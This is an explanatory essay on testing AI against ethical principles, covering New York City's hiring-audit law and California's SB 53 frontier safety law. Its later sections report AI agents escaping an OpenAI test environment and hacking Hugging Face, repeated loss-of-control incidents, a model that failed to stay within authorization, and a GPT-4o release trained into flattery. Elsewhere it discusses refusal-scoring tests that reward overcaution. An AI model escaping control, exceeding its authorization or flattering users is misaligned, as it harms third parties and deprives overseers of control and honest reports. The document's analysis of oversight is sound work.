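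### A law with no passing score

New York City chose the impact ratio. Its Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithms, according to *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024). An employer that uses an "automated employment decision tool" must have an independent auditor test it every year for differences by sex, race and ethnicity. The employer must also publish a summary with the impact ratios and tell applicants that it uses the tool. The fine is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

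The law does not set a passing score, so it lets an employer whose tool has an impact ratio of 0.6 publish the figure and keep using the tool. The idea was that applicants would avoid employers with bad results, and that employers would want better tools to escape embarrassment and lawsuits under older discrimination laws.

Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the city's rules also leave auditors to decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

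The law's biggest gap is in who has to do an audit. It covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human decisions. Under the city's rules, a tool meets that standard if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached another way. *New York City's Law for Disclosure of AI in Hiring Falls Short* (2024), from the state's accountancy society, NYSSCPA, reports that an earlier version of the rules would have covered most such tools.

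Suppose two employers buy the same tool for ranking applicants. The first gives the tool's score 40% of the weight in each decision, and an interview and a CV 30% each. The second gives the interview 40%, and the score and the CV 30% each. Only the first has to commission an audit, although the tool ranks applicants identically for both. Employers also decide for themselves which case they fall under, and applicants can't see the weights. *New York Lawmakers Aim to Close Loopholes*, by Fisher Phillips, a law firm that represents employers, explains that a company can properly say it isn't covered as long as human managers play the predominant role.

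### How many employers complied?

In late 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students act as job seekers and search the websites of 391 employers for up to half an hour each. The students found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13. Only 11 employers had published both.

About 95% of the employers had no published audit that the researchers could find, but they didn't all necessarily break the law. An employer might not use such a tool, might have decided that its tool isn't covered, or might have hidden the report on a page that nobody could find. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where outsiders can't tell whether an employer without a published audit is breaking the law. When the researchers wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law didn't apply to them. The sample came mostly from companies that hire Cornell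 graduates, so employers of warehouse or restaurant workers may behave differently.

Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published reports were below 0.8, the threshold set by the four-fifths rule. Wright and colleagues doubt that nearly all hiring tools are that fair, because auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many, perhaps most, tools on the market violate the rule. Some auditors also had clients who paid for an audit and then chose not to publish it.

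Such a client may have been acting sensibly. An employer that stays silent risks a fine of at most about $550,000 a year for a single continuing violation, and only if the city notices. Publishing a ratio of 0.6 would give rejected applicants evidence for a discrimination case that could cost the employer much more. The federal part of that risk has since shrunk because President Trump ordered agencies in April 2025 to give low priority to cases based on unequal results, but applicants can still sue.

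Gerchick and colleagues later collected every audit they could find up to November 2024, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports. These covered only about 2% of the 500 largest American companies. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. That share is much higher than nine in 386, but a single audit can contain dozens of ratios, for example one for Asian women and another for Hispanic men, and one low ratio is enough to count the audit in the 53%. The two studies also covered different sets of reports.

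Even the good ratios are unreliable, because 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 white applicants and 45 of 100 Black applicants, a ratio of 0.9. Another 50 applicants didn't state their race. If all 50 were Black and the tool rejected them all, its selection rate for Black applicants would be 45 out of 150, or 30%, and the ratio would be 0.6. If it selected them all, the ratio would be about 1.27. Gerchick and colleagues calculated such ranges for the published audits and found that, in the worst case, 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. The share fell to 28% if the applicants with missing data resembled the others in race and sex.

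Some audits provided almost no evidence about real hiring. Employers without enough data may use data pooled from other employers, so a company can publish an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants. Auditors may also use "test data" if there isn't enough real data, and at least one auditor produced applicants' scores with a random number generator. Those scores didn't depend on an applicant's group, so the tool was almost certain to do well.

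### What did the city do about it?

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law mainly by waiting for complaints. This was unlikely to work well because applicants rejected by a tool usually don't know it exists.

In a December 2025 review, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the department's first two years of enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that when the Comptroller's staff phoned the city's hotline with test complaints, 75% of the calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt add in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer.

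The department had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, including doubts about whether some auditors were independent. The department had a workbook for such reviews and could have consulted the city's technology office, but it used neither. Even where employers had published audits and the rules were fairly specific, two public bodies reached very different results from the same documents.

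The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and had limited resources. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, according to Timko and Schmidt, whose employer carries out bias audits under the law. It declined to look for violators without a complaint, to find out why so few people complained, or to investigate all 17 potential violations.

The city has since changed course, at least in general. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, along with more money, more staff and a new research division. The law firm lists algorithmic decision-making among Levine's early priorities and advises companies to inventory their hiring tools. Law firms gain when clients worry about enforcement, but the department's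 budget did grow. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also requires a study of how such tools affect employees.

Stricter enforcement would catch employers that ignore the law or publish poor audits. It wouldn't reach an employer that keeps its tool's score at 30% of the decision, because that employer hasn't broken the law. State legislators have proposed bills that would close this gap and let applicants sue employers and the companies that make the tools.

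The law has still had some effect. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) found that some employers had stopped using the tools even though nobody was enforcing the rules, and one company told Wright and colleagues that it didn't use them for jobs in the city. Whether this helped applicants is unknown, because the law doesn't require anyone to measure the bias of the managers who made the decisions instead. Without the published audits, researchers would not have discovered the missing data or the random scores.

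### Does the number measure the right thing?

A test can have a clear indicator, honest data and a strict enforcer and still be bad if the indicator doesn't capture the principle. Social scientists call this a problem of construct validity, which is how well a measure captures the concept it is meant to measure. Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach applied the idea to AI fairness in 2021, pointing out that nobody can directly observe qualities such as risk, merit or need. Developers have to infer them from what they can observe, and many harms blamed on algorithms come from bad assumptions at that stage.

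In one well-known case, American health systems used software to choose patients for extra care. The care was meant for those who needed it most, but the developer measured need by future medical costs. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues showed that less money was spent on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so the software rated Black patients' needs as lower. Correcting this would have raised the share of Black patients who automatically qualified for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. Because the software predicted costs well for both groups, testing how accurately it did so would not have revealed the problem.

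Jacobs and Wallach recommend checking whether a measure covers all the important parts of the concept, whether it agrees with other measures of the same thing, and how its use affects people. For the health software, the second check would have been enough to reveal the problem, because the costs did not match the patients' blood pressure and other medical records.

New York's rules have a similar weakness. When a tool scores applicants without selecting any, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median, the middle score. But employers usually interview only the few highest scorers. Suppose a tool scores 100 men and 100 women, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1, which means the rates are equal. The employer then interviews the 20 highest scorers, of whom 16 are men and four are women, so the ratio for interviews is 4/16, or 0.25. The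 audit correctly reports a ratio of 1, but the employer didn't use the median to decide whom to interview.

The same doubt applies to the base rates in Chouldechova's identity. An employer can't observe who "would do the job well", so it may use past managers' ratings. If those managers underrated women, the data will undercount the women who would do well, and a tool that looks equally accurate for both sexes will repeat the managers' mistake.

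### When people aim at the test

Even a valid measure can stop working once it becomes a target and people have a reason to improve their score on it. This is known as Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart.

In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of its GPT-4o model that flattered people and agreed with their bad ideas. The company wanted ChatGPT to be helpful, and it had made users' thumbs-up clicks, one sign of helpfulness, part of the model's training. People tend to click thumbs-up on helpful answers, but they also click it on flattery, so the training rewarded both. The standard tests and a trial with a small number of users had looked good, although some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off. OpenAI withdrew the version within days.

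Employers could also manipulate their results to meet the four-fifths rule. An employer whose tool selected 50 men and 30 women could raise the ratio to 0.8 by inviting ten more women to a first interview and then rejecting them all. Wright and colleagues note that researchers have long found measurements less reliable near the cutoff for a decision. Adding a passing score to New York's law would therefore give it more force, but also give employers a stronger reason to manipulate the figures.

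Regulators can make manipulation harder by measuring the ratio at several stages, including the final job offers, by keeping some of the test data secret, and by choosing the auditors themselves, which made pollution audits in Gujarat far more honest. These measures cost money, and the department in New York was struggling to read 32 reports.

An auditor can also help a company look better than it is. Ellen Goodman and Julia Trehu warned in 2022 about "audit-washing", where a company uses a weak or narrow audit to suggest that an outsider has approved its AI. Gerchick and colleagues describe a hiring software company that wrote that its audit had made sure its screening features were "not influenced by any biases". The audit could not have shown this, since the law covers only sex, race and ethnicity, not age or disability. The public version also left out the number of applicants in each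 group. Another auditor declared that tools had "passed" when data on race or sex was missing for most applicants, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed anyone.

Audit-washing is harder to spot than a vague principle because it comes with tables, precise figures and an outside firm's name. An employer that buys the software may believe the company's claim. The best defence is to compare what the company says with what the auditor tested, which is possible only when the company publishes the audit and not just its conclusion.

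### Can other principles have tests?

Fairness has attracted more tests than most principles. Tan, Wang and Li (2026) think this has led researchers to neglect others, especially the principle of doing no harm. In *Ethics Testing*, they propose a way to test systems that generate text, code or images. The tester picks a principle and takes the criteria from a published list of harms, such as threats or the exposure of private information. The tester then alters a harmless request to add something harmful and records whether the system refuses. For instance, a request to tidy up software might become a request to rename part of it "genocide". In five case studies, altered requests could get systems to produce unethical content without giving any warning.

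This does turn "do no harm" into a test that developers can run quickly, but Tan and colleagues acknowledge that testers have no agreed way to judge the outputs. A program that contains the word "genocide" might be abusive, or it might belong to a museum that is cataloguing testimony. If developers counted refusals as successes, a system that also refused the museum could get a perfect score. The score would lack construct validity because it would measure refusal instead of harm avoidance, and it would soon run into Goodhart's law as developers optimized for it.

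Ease of measurement also affects which principles get attention. Papademas and colleagues suggest that tools for fairness and robustness are so common in the OECD's catalogue partly because bias and stability are easier to quantify. Far fewer tools deal with whether people can understand an AI system's decisions. Training courses and other educational tools were the rarest, although people need to know what an impact ratio leaves out to use it sensibly. A company that buys whatever tests are available may end up measuring bias in many ways without checking whether rejected applicants can find out why they were rejected.

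### Should some values stay out of the numbers?

Some critics think it is a mistake to turn ethical principles into tests. The London think tank Chatham House argues that concepts such as fairness "cannot be codified with concrete, testable numerical metrics". People use judgement in grey areas and unusual cases, and on this view a rule that a computer can follow is no longer an ethical rule. Chatham House also points out that the people an AI system deals with change over time, so a tool that passed a bias test last year may fail it now.

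The objection is right about definitions. An impact ratio of 0.8 doesn't define fairness, and Chouldechova's identity gives a precise reason to doubt that any single number could. A company that announces its AI is "92% fair" has misunderstood the problem. The objection's practical point is a good reason to repeat tests, and New York's law requires a new audit every year.

But a number can be evidence about a value without defining it. A temperature of 40 degrees is a reason to examine a patient, even though being healthy means more than having a temperature of 37. The four-fifths rule was meant to work in the same way, with a low ratio leading to an investigation in which people can use their judgement. Without the number, many of those investigations would never start, because a rejected applicant sees only the decision about them and can't tell that the tool rejected 70 of the 100 women.

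A harder objection is that some values shouldn't be traded against others, and scoring them encourages people to do so. If dignity gets a six and efficiency a nine, somebody will add them up. The answer is to combine the scores carefully. The AI Ethics Impact Group allows for "killer" effects, where crossing an agreed limit on one indicator matters however good the others are. The EU's ban on social scoring works the same way, because a government can't make a banned system legal by making it more accurate.

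A test also doesn't need to be numerical. Many of the observables in the VCIO model are plain descriptions, such as whether information about a model is available to everyone, only to the people it affects, or to nobody. An auditor doesn't have to measure respect to check whether a hospital lets patients appeal to a person against an AI's surgery ranking. Counting the appeals wouldn't measure dignity, but it would still be useful. If 400 patients appealed in a year and the reviewer never changed a ranking, the auditor would have good reason to ask whether the reviewer was allowed to change one.

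## What happens when the law holds developers to their own safety promises?

New York City told employers which ratio to publish, but let them keep using a hiring tool however badly it scored. California, by contrast, lets developers of the most advanced AI models choose their own tests and limits, but since 1 January 2026 it has been able to fine the largest ones for not following what they wrote. The first year brought accusations against OpenAI and a lawsuit, although the state based the suit on much older laws.

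### How a frontier safety framework works

At the Seoul summit, companies agreed to publish frontier safety frameworks, in which they promise to add specific safeguards or stop if tests show that a model has specific dangerous capabilities. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, proposed the idea in 2023, according to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Such a promise is useful because the company makes it before it knows how the next model will score or how much a delay would cost.

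OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, has three tiers for hacking ability. One way for a model to reach the top tier is to develop, without human help, working zero-day exploits "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems". A zero-day exploit takes advantage of a flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about.

OpenAI can't test a model on real power stations, so it measures proxies, such as how the model does on practice tasks. It decides in advance which scores suggest that a model has reached a new tier, but the framework doesn't specify those scores or how many systems count as "many". OpenAI also makes the decision itself, using the scores to inform a "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". If it concludes that the remaining risk is unacceptable, it won't deploy the model until extra safeguards reduce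 the risk enough. The framework doesn't tie any particular safeguard to the top tier.

Some of this flexibility is sensible, because tests can miss abilities that users later discover. OpenAI treats a test result as a lower bound on what a model can do, and it has sometimes assumed that a model had crossed a threshold because it couldn't rule that out. But a company that can use its judgement to override a reassuring score can also override an alarming one, and outsiders would struggle to tell which it had done.

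Elon Musk's company xAI wrote a much more precise threshold in August 2025. Gallagher describes it in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an essay for the Midas Project, a non-profit that tracks whether AI companies keep their promises.

| | OpenAI's top hacking tier | xAI's limit on lying |
|---|---|---|
| What the company measures | Proxies for the ability to attack well-defended systems | How often a model lies on MASK, a public test of honesty |
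| Threshold | Scores that the framework doesn't give, plus other evidence | More than 50% |
| Who judges | OpenAI | xAI, but anyone can compare the score with the limit |
| What follows | No deployment without enough extra safeguards | No deployment |

A week after publishing its 50% limit on lying, xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9%. The company said the limit didn't apply because the model was for coding. Gallagher replies that losing control is arguably a bigger danger with models that act on their own, as coding models often do. A later xAI model scored 49%, just inside the limit. The limit didn't stop the coding model's release, and 50% is worryingly high. But because the limit was precise, critics could point to the breach within days.

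### What California requires

The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, became law in September 2025. As Mayer Brown (2025) explains, it applies to developers that have trained, or started training, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The heaviest duties fall on those whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. These large developers must:

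- write and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and follow it;
- publish a report with each new frontier model, which according to Goodwin (2025) has to summarise the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and what part outsiders played;
- tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury;
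- give the state confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It also forbids materially false statements about such risks and protects employees who report them. Large developers face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it.

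SB 53 lists topics a framework must cover, including thresholds, safeguards and the use of outside assessors, but it doesn't specify what the thresholds should be. Legislators chose this approach after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) described SB 53 as "much narrower than its predecessor" and "very light-touch". CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds the same pattern across American states, where modest laws that mirror industry practice have passed and the most demanding bills have failed.

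Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) objects that the law provides only "disclosure of intent" when catastrophic risks call for verified compliance. This slightly understates the law's force, since a company can be fined for ignoring its stated intent. But no official routinely checks whether a company has followed its framework.

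New York's RAISE Act also makes large developers publish and follow a framework. It gives them 72 hours to report an incident, and the maximum fine rises to $3 million for repeat violations. Illinois legislators went further with SB 315, which would require an independent auditor to check whether developers follow their own safety commitments. Faegre Drinker (2026) called it the first such requirement in the country and reported in June that the governor planned to sign it.

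### Did OpenAI skip an assessment it had promised?

*OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times that year. OpenAI's framework has four categories of risk: hacking; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over a model. But when OpenAI released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September, it didn't publish a tier in any category for any of the three releases.

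OpenAI answered that it was "confident" it had complied. It had published assessments of these models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach, and had rated Astra "critical" for hacking, the highest rating. The Midas Project replied that the older framework doesn't assess loss of control.

The accusation about tiers is weaker than it looks, because OpenAI never plainly promised to publish a tier for every model. It wrote that it estimates risks "where appropriate and practicable using risk tiers". It also described most of its loss-of-control tiers as exploratory and hadn't defined any for manipulation.

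The accusation about loss of control is stronger. In its framework, OpenAI states without qualification that it currently estimates the severity and probability of harm from loss of control. It also says it publishes details of its assessments "in system cards or in other reporting" when a model launches. (A system card is a developer's report on a model's abilities and risks.) So if OpenAI assessed Astra for loss of control, it should have published a summary of the results, which SB 53 also requires. If it didn't assess Astra for this risk, it didn't follow its framework.

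OpenAI's best defence is probably that it did the assessment under another name. For example, the Preparedness Framework covers AI that improves itself, which OpenAI's legal framework treats as one source of loss of control. The attorney general or a court would have to decide whether such a partial assessment is enough. Neither has publicly done so, and the Midas Project can't bring the case itself. Three violations would cost OpenAI at most $3 million.

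### Earlier arguments over wording

The Midas Project had made a similar accusation in February about GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model that OpenAI rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project argued that under the Preparedness Framework this rating required safeguards against misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developer doesn't intend. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI disagreed but conceded that its wording was "ambiguous". OpenAI said it had meant to require the safeguards only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" the ability to work independently for long periods, which it believed the model lacked.

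Gallagher points out that OpenAI also said it had no robust way to test for that ability. Two outside commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler, found the original wording clear.

OpenAI wrote the sentence and then decided what it meant, so it benefited from the ambiguity. In contract law, courts often interpret an unclear term against the party that drafted it. A similar rule for safety frameworks would give companies a reason to write them clearly.

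Google had a similar dispute that month over its promise to run new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". It released a version of Deep Think that scored 84.6% on a reasoning test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google first told the Midas Project that its evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro covered the update, then said it had run additional ones. Outsiders could see that the gain was large, but Google hadn't specified which tests counted or how big an increase was "material".

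### Why the law missed the July 2026 hack

AI agents that had escaped from a closed OpenAI test environment broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that state officials said the incident didn't meet SB 53's reporting threshold. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, cites Politico's finding that the incident also fell outside the law's enforcement rules. The public learned of it because OpenAI disclosed it.

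The main reason is that SB 53 mostly defines a critical incident by the harm it causes. Losing control of a model counts if somebody dies or gets hurt, and nobody did. A separate trigger covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but only if the deception demonstrates a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The reports that developers must publish with new models don't cover these agents either, because they ran on experimental models that OpenAI hadn't released.

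Aviation regulators collect reports of near misses as well as crashes, because a near miss can reveal a fault before it kills anyone. By that standard, California set its threshold in the wrong place. If a model breaks into another company's computers, its developer's controls have failed, even if the model does little damage. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, told Pho that Newsom should have signed the earlier bill.

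### California sues under older laws

California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation into the hack. His office then served OpenAI with a subpoena on 30 September, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). On 16 November, Bonta sued the company in San Francisco.

The title page of California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two laws, neither of them SB 53. The first is the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, but "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and kept testing despite signs that its safeguards were inadequate.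 He also alleges that OpenAI learned of the attack only days later, when Hugging Face reported it.

The second is the law of public nuisance, which covers interference with rights shared by a whole community. Bonta argues that OpenAI's testing endangers anyone with a computer connected to the internet. He alleges that the company admitted to losing control of agents more than 80 times during tests. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) adds that, according to the complaint, OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents.

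In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), OpenAI says the suit seems to single it out for a problem every major AI lab has found. It says that since the hack it has published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with the attorney general. Bonta disputes that it cooperated, complaining that it answered his subpoenas with little beyond public information and redacted messages. No court has yet ruled on these claims.

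To prove the claim that OpenAI misled people, Bonta has to point to something it told them. A specific assurance of constant oversight is much better evidence than a statement that the company cares about safety, because courts tend to dismiss vague statements as advertising that no reasonable person relies on. The nuisance claim doesn't depend on promises, so a company can't escape it by writing a vaguer framework.

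The nuisance claim may be harder to win. California won such a claim against companies that promoted lead paint for homes while knowing it was dangerous, and an appeals court upheld most of that ruling in 2017. But the lead was still on people's walls, whereas the attack on Hugging Face ended after about two and a half days. Bonta will probably have to persuade the court that the testing itself is a continuing danger.

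The state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the penalty would be

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

A court could reach a much larger sum by counting violations differently, for example by counting every misleading statement. Even so, the state's other requests matter more. It wants a judge to order OpenAI to change how it works and to give up any profits from the alleged violations.

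### OpenAI asks for a tougher law

On 21 August, three months before the suit, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against the year before. OpenAI wanted developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could "bypass a third party's security controls" and expose confidential information. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development.

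That would fill a gap. If Bonta is right that OpenAI heard about the attack from its victim, a stricter duty to report wouldn't have helped much by itself, because a company can't report an incident it hasn't noticed. But monitoring won't inform the public unless the law also makes companies report what they find.

*OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes Darren Kimura, who heads a company that sells AI control systems. Kimura thinks the extra rules might protect the public but could also become a "moat" against smaller competitors that can't afford to comply. OpenAI made much the same argument in 2025, when it told Newsom that large firms can absorb compliance costs but "early-stage teams often cannot". The worry seems limited for now, since SB 53's heaviest duties start at $500 million in revenue. It would become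 more serious if legislators extended the new rules to smaller developers.

### Does punishing broken promises produce vaguer ones?

SB 53 punishes a company for breaking its framework but requires little of the framework itself, so a cautious lawyer would remove anything specific enough to break. For example, a company that wrote "We will give outside testers 30 days with every new model" could be fined for giving them less time. OpenAI actually wrote that it "may solicit and obtain input from external experts", which could not lead to a fine because "may" doesn't commit the company to doing it.

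Both Anthropic and OpenAI now have two documents each, one voluntary and one for the law.

| | Voluntary policy | Framework for SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy (2023): if a model reaches a given capability, add given safeguards or pause. Version 3.0 (February 2026) dropped the promise to pause. | Frontier Compliance Framework, published just before the law took effect: risk tiers and a general approach to safeguards |
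| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework (2023, revised 2025): safeguards before release at the "high" level, and during development at "critical" | Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026): tiers for most risks, with safeguards "as appropriate" |

Gallagher describes Anthropic's legal framework as much thinner than its voluntary policy, with no binding safeguards attached to the framework's tiers. Gallagher thinks an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed the framework, because it is so easy to follow.

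Anthropic gave a different reason for splitting the documents. It said the voluntary policy would describe what best practice should be, even where that goes beyond the law or differs from it. This is reasonable, because a company may write more ambitious rules if it can try them out without risking a fine. But the public then loses the right to hold the company to its most ambitious promises.

The pattern fits the objection, but it comes from only two companies, and OpenAI's document may be general partly because it also has to satisfy the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI had also loosened its promises months before SB 53 passed. In April 2025, it reserved the right to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

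The law also poorly explains why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, because that promise was in the voluntary policy. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that the company couldn't make commitments on its own while competitors were "blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gave a subtler reason. He said the threat of a pause had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He didn't think Anthropic had given in to this pressure, but evaluators have a reason to hope for a low score if a high one would cost their company months of sales.

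Both reasons are good evidence that strict promises are hard for one company to keep alone, but they are weaker arguments for giving up the promises. The problem Karnofsky describes would shrink if someone outside the company judged the tests, and the one Kaplan describes would shrink if the law required the same of every competitor.

Critics of SB 53 often make two complaints that are in some tension. They say its fines are too small to change what companies do, and that fear of punishment makes companies write less. Suppose a company thinks there is a 20% chance that it will break a specific promise, and a 50% chance that the state would then win the maximum fine. The promise has an expected cost of

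0.20 × 0.50 × $1,000,000 = $100,000

A fine of $1 million is trivial for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, and it won't persuade one to keep a promise if that means delaying a product by months. But deleting the promise costs even less than the fine, so even a small expected fine can lead a company to drop a promise that brings it no benefit. Low fines can therefore discourage companies from making promises without doing much to make them keep the ones they have made. Higher fines would make companies more careful to follow their frameworks, but would also give them a stronger reason to keep the frameworks vague.

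Voluntary promises can still affect decisions. In August 2026, OpenAI said that Astra had reached its "critical" threshold for hacking, and it paused some internal work until it had better security. In late September, it decided against releasing a newer Astra model that "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization" (Parks, 2026, *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns*). Both decisions came soon after the hack, and the state was already investigating when OpenAI made the second, so the company may have been responding to that pressure more than to its own policies.

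The best answer to the objection is to set a minimum standard that limits how vague a company's framework can be. Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst, has argued that SB 53 is better without one, because the technology changes too quickly for policymakers to know the best rules. Gallagher partly agrees and suggests borrowing from accounting. In the United States, a specialist board supervised by a federal regulator writes the accounting rules that auditors check companies against, rather than Congress or the companies themselves. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark have proposed a version for AI in which the government sets the outcomes it wants and licenses competing private bodies to work out how to achieve them. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, and any such body would have to guard against the companies it oversees choosing its rules.

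### What the Carnegie report proposes

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends the basic design of SB 53. Legislators who act too early may lock in rules that don't work, and those who wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. The report proposes trusting companies, which have most of the expertise, to design their own safety practices and publish the evidence for them, while giving public bodies the power to verify the companies' claims.

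California has done more of the trusting than the verifying so far. Ziosi and colleagues recommend three main improvements:

1. California should strengthen the system of people and organisations that evaluate models and assess companies' safety practices. This could have helped with the missing loss-of-control assessment, since a qualified outsider could have established whether OpenAI had done one.
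2. It should make sure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents, so that it doesn't depend on companies choosing to disclose events like the July hack.
3. It should prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. Such a system could be improving quickly inside a company before the public had access to it, when a report published at release would come too late.

They also leave California some choices about how to apply the law, including which companies it should cover and how detailed frameworks need to be. If officials accept a framework that promises only that a company will act "as appropriate", even an excellent auditor will have nothing definite to check.

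Several contributors have since joined organisations with a stake in the outcome: one of the writers now works at Anthropic, another works at the California office that receives incident reports, and Ball, who advised on the report, works at OpenAI. The report discloses all of these moves. They don't make its recommendations wrong, and two of its three recommendations would subject companies like Anthropic and OpenAI to more scrutiny. But the moves show that few people understand frontier AI well enough to check it, and that developers can afford to hire many of them.
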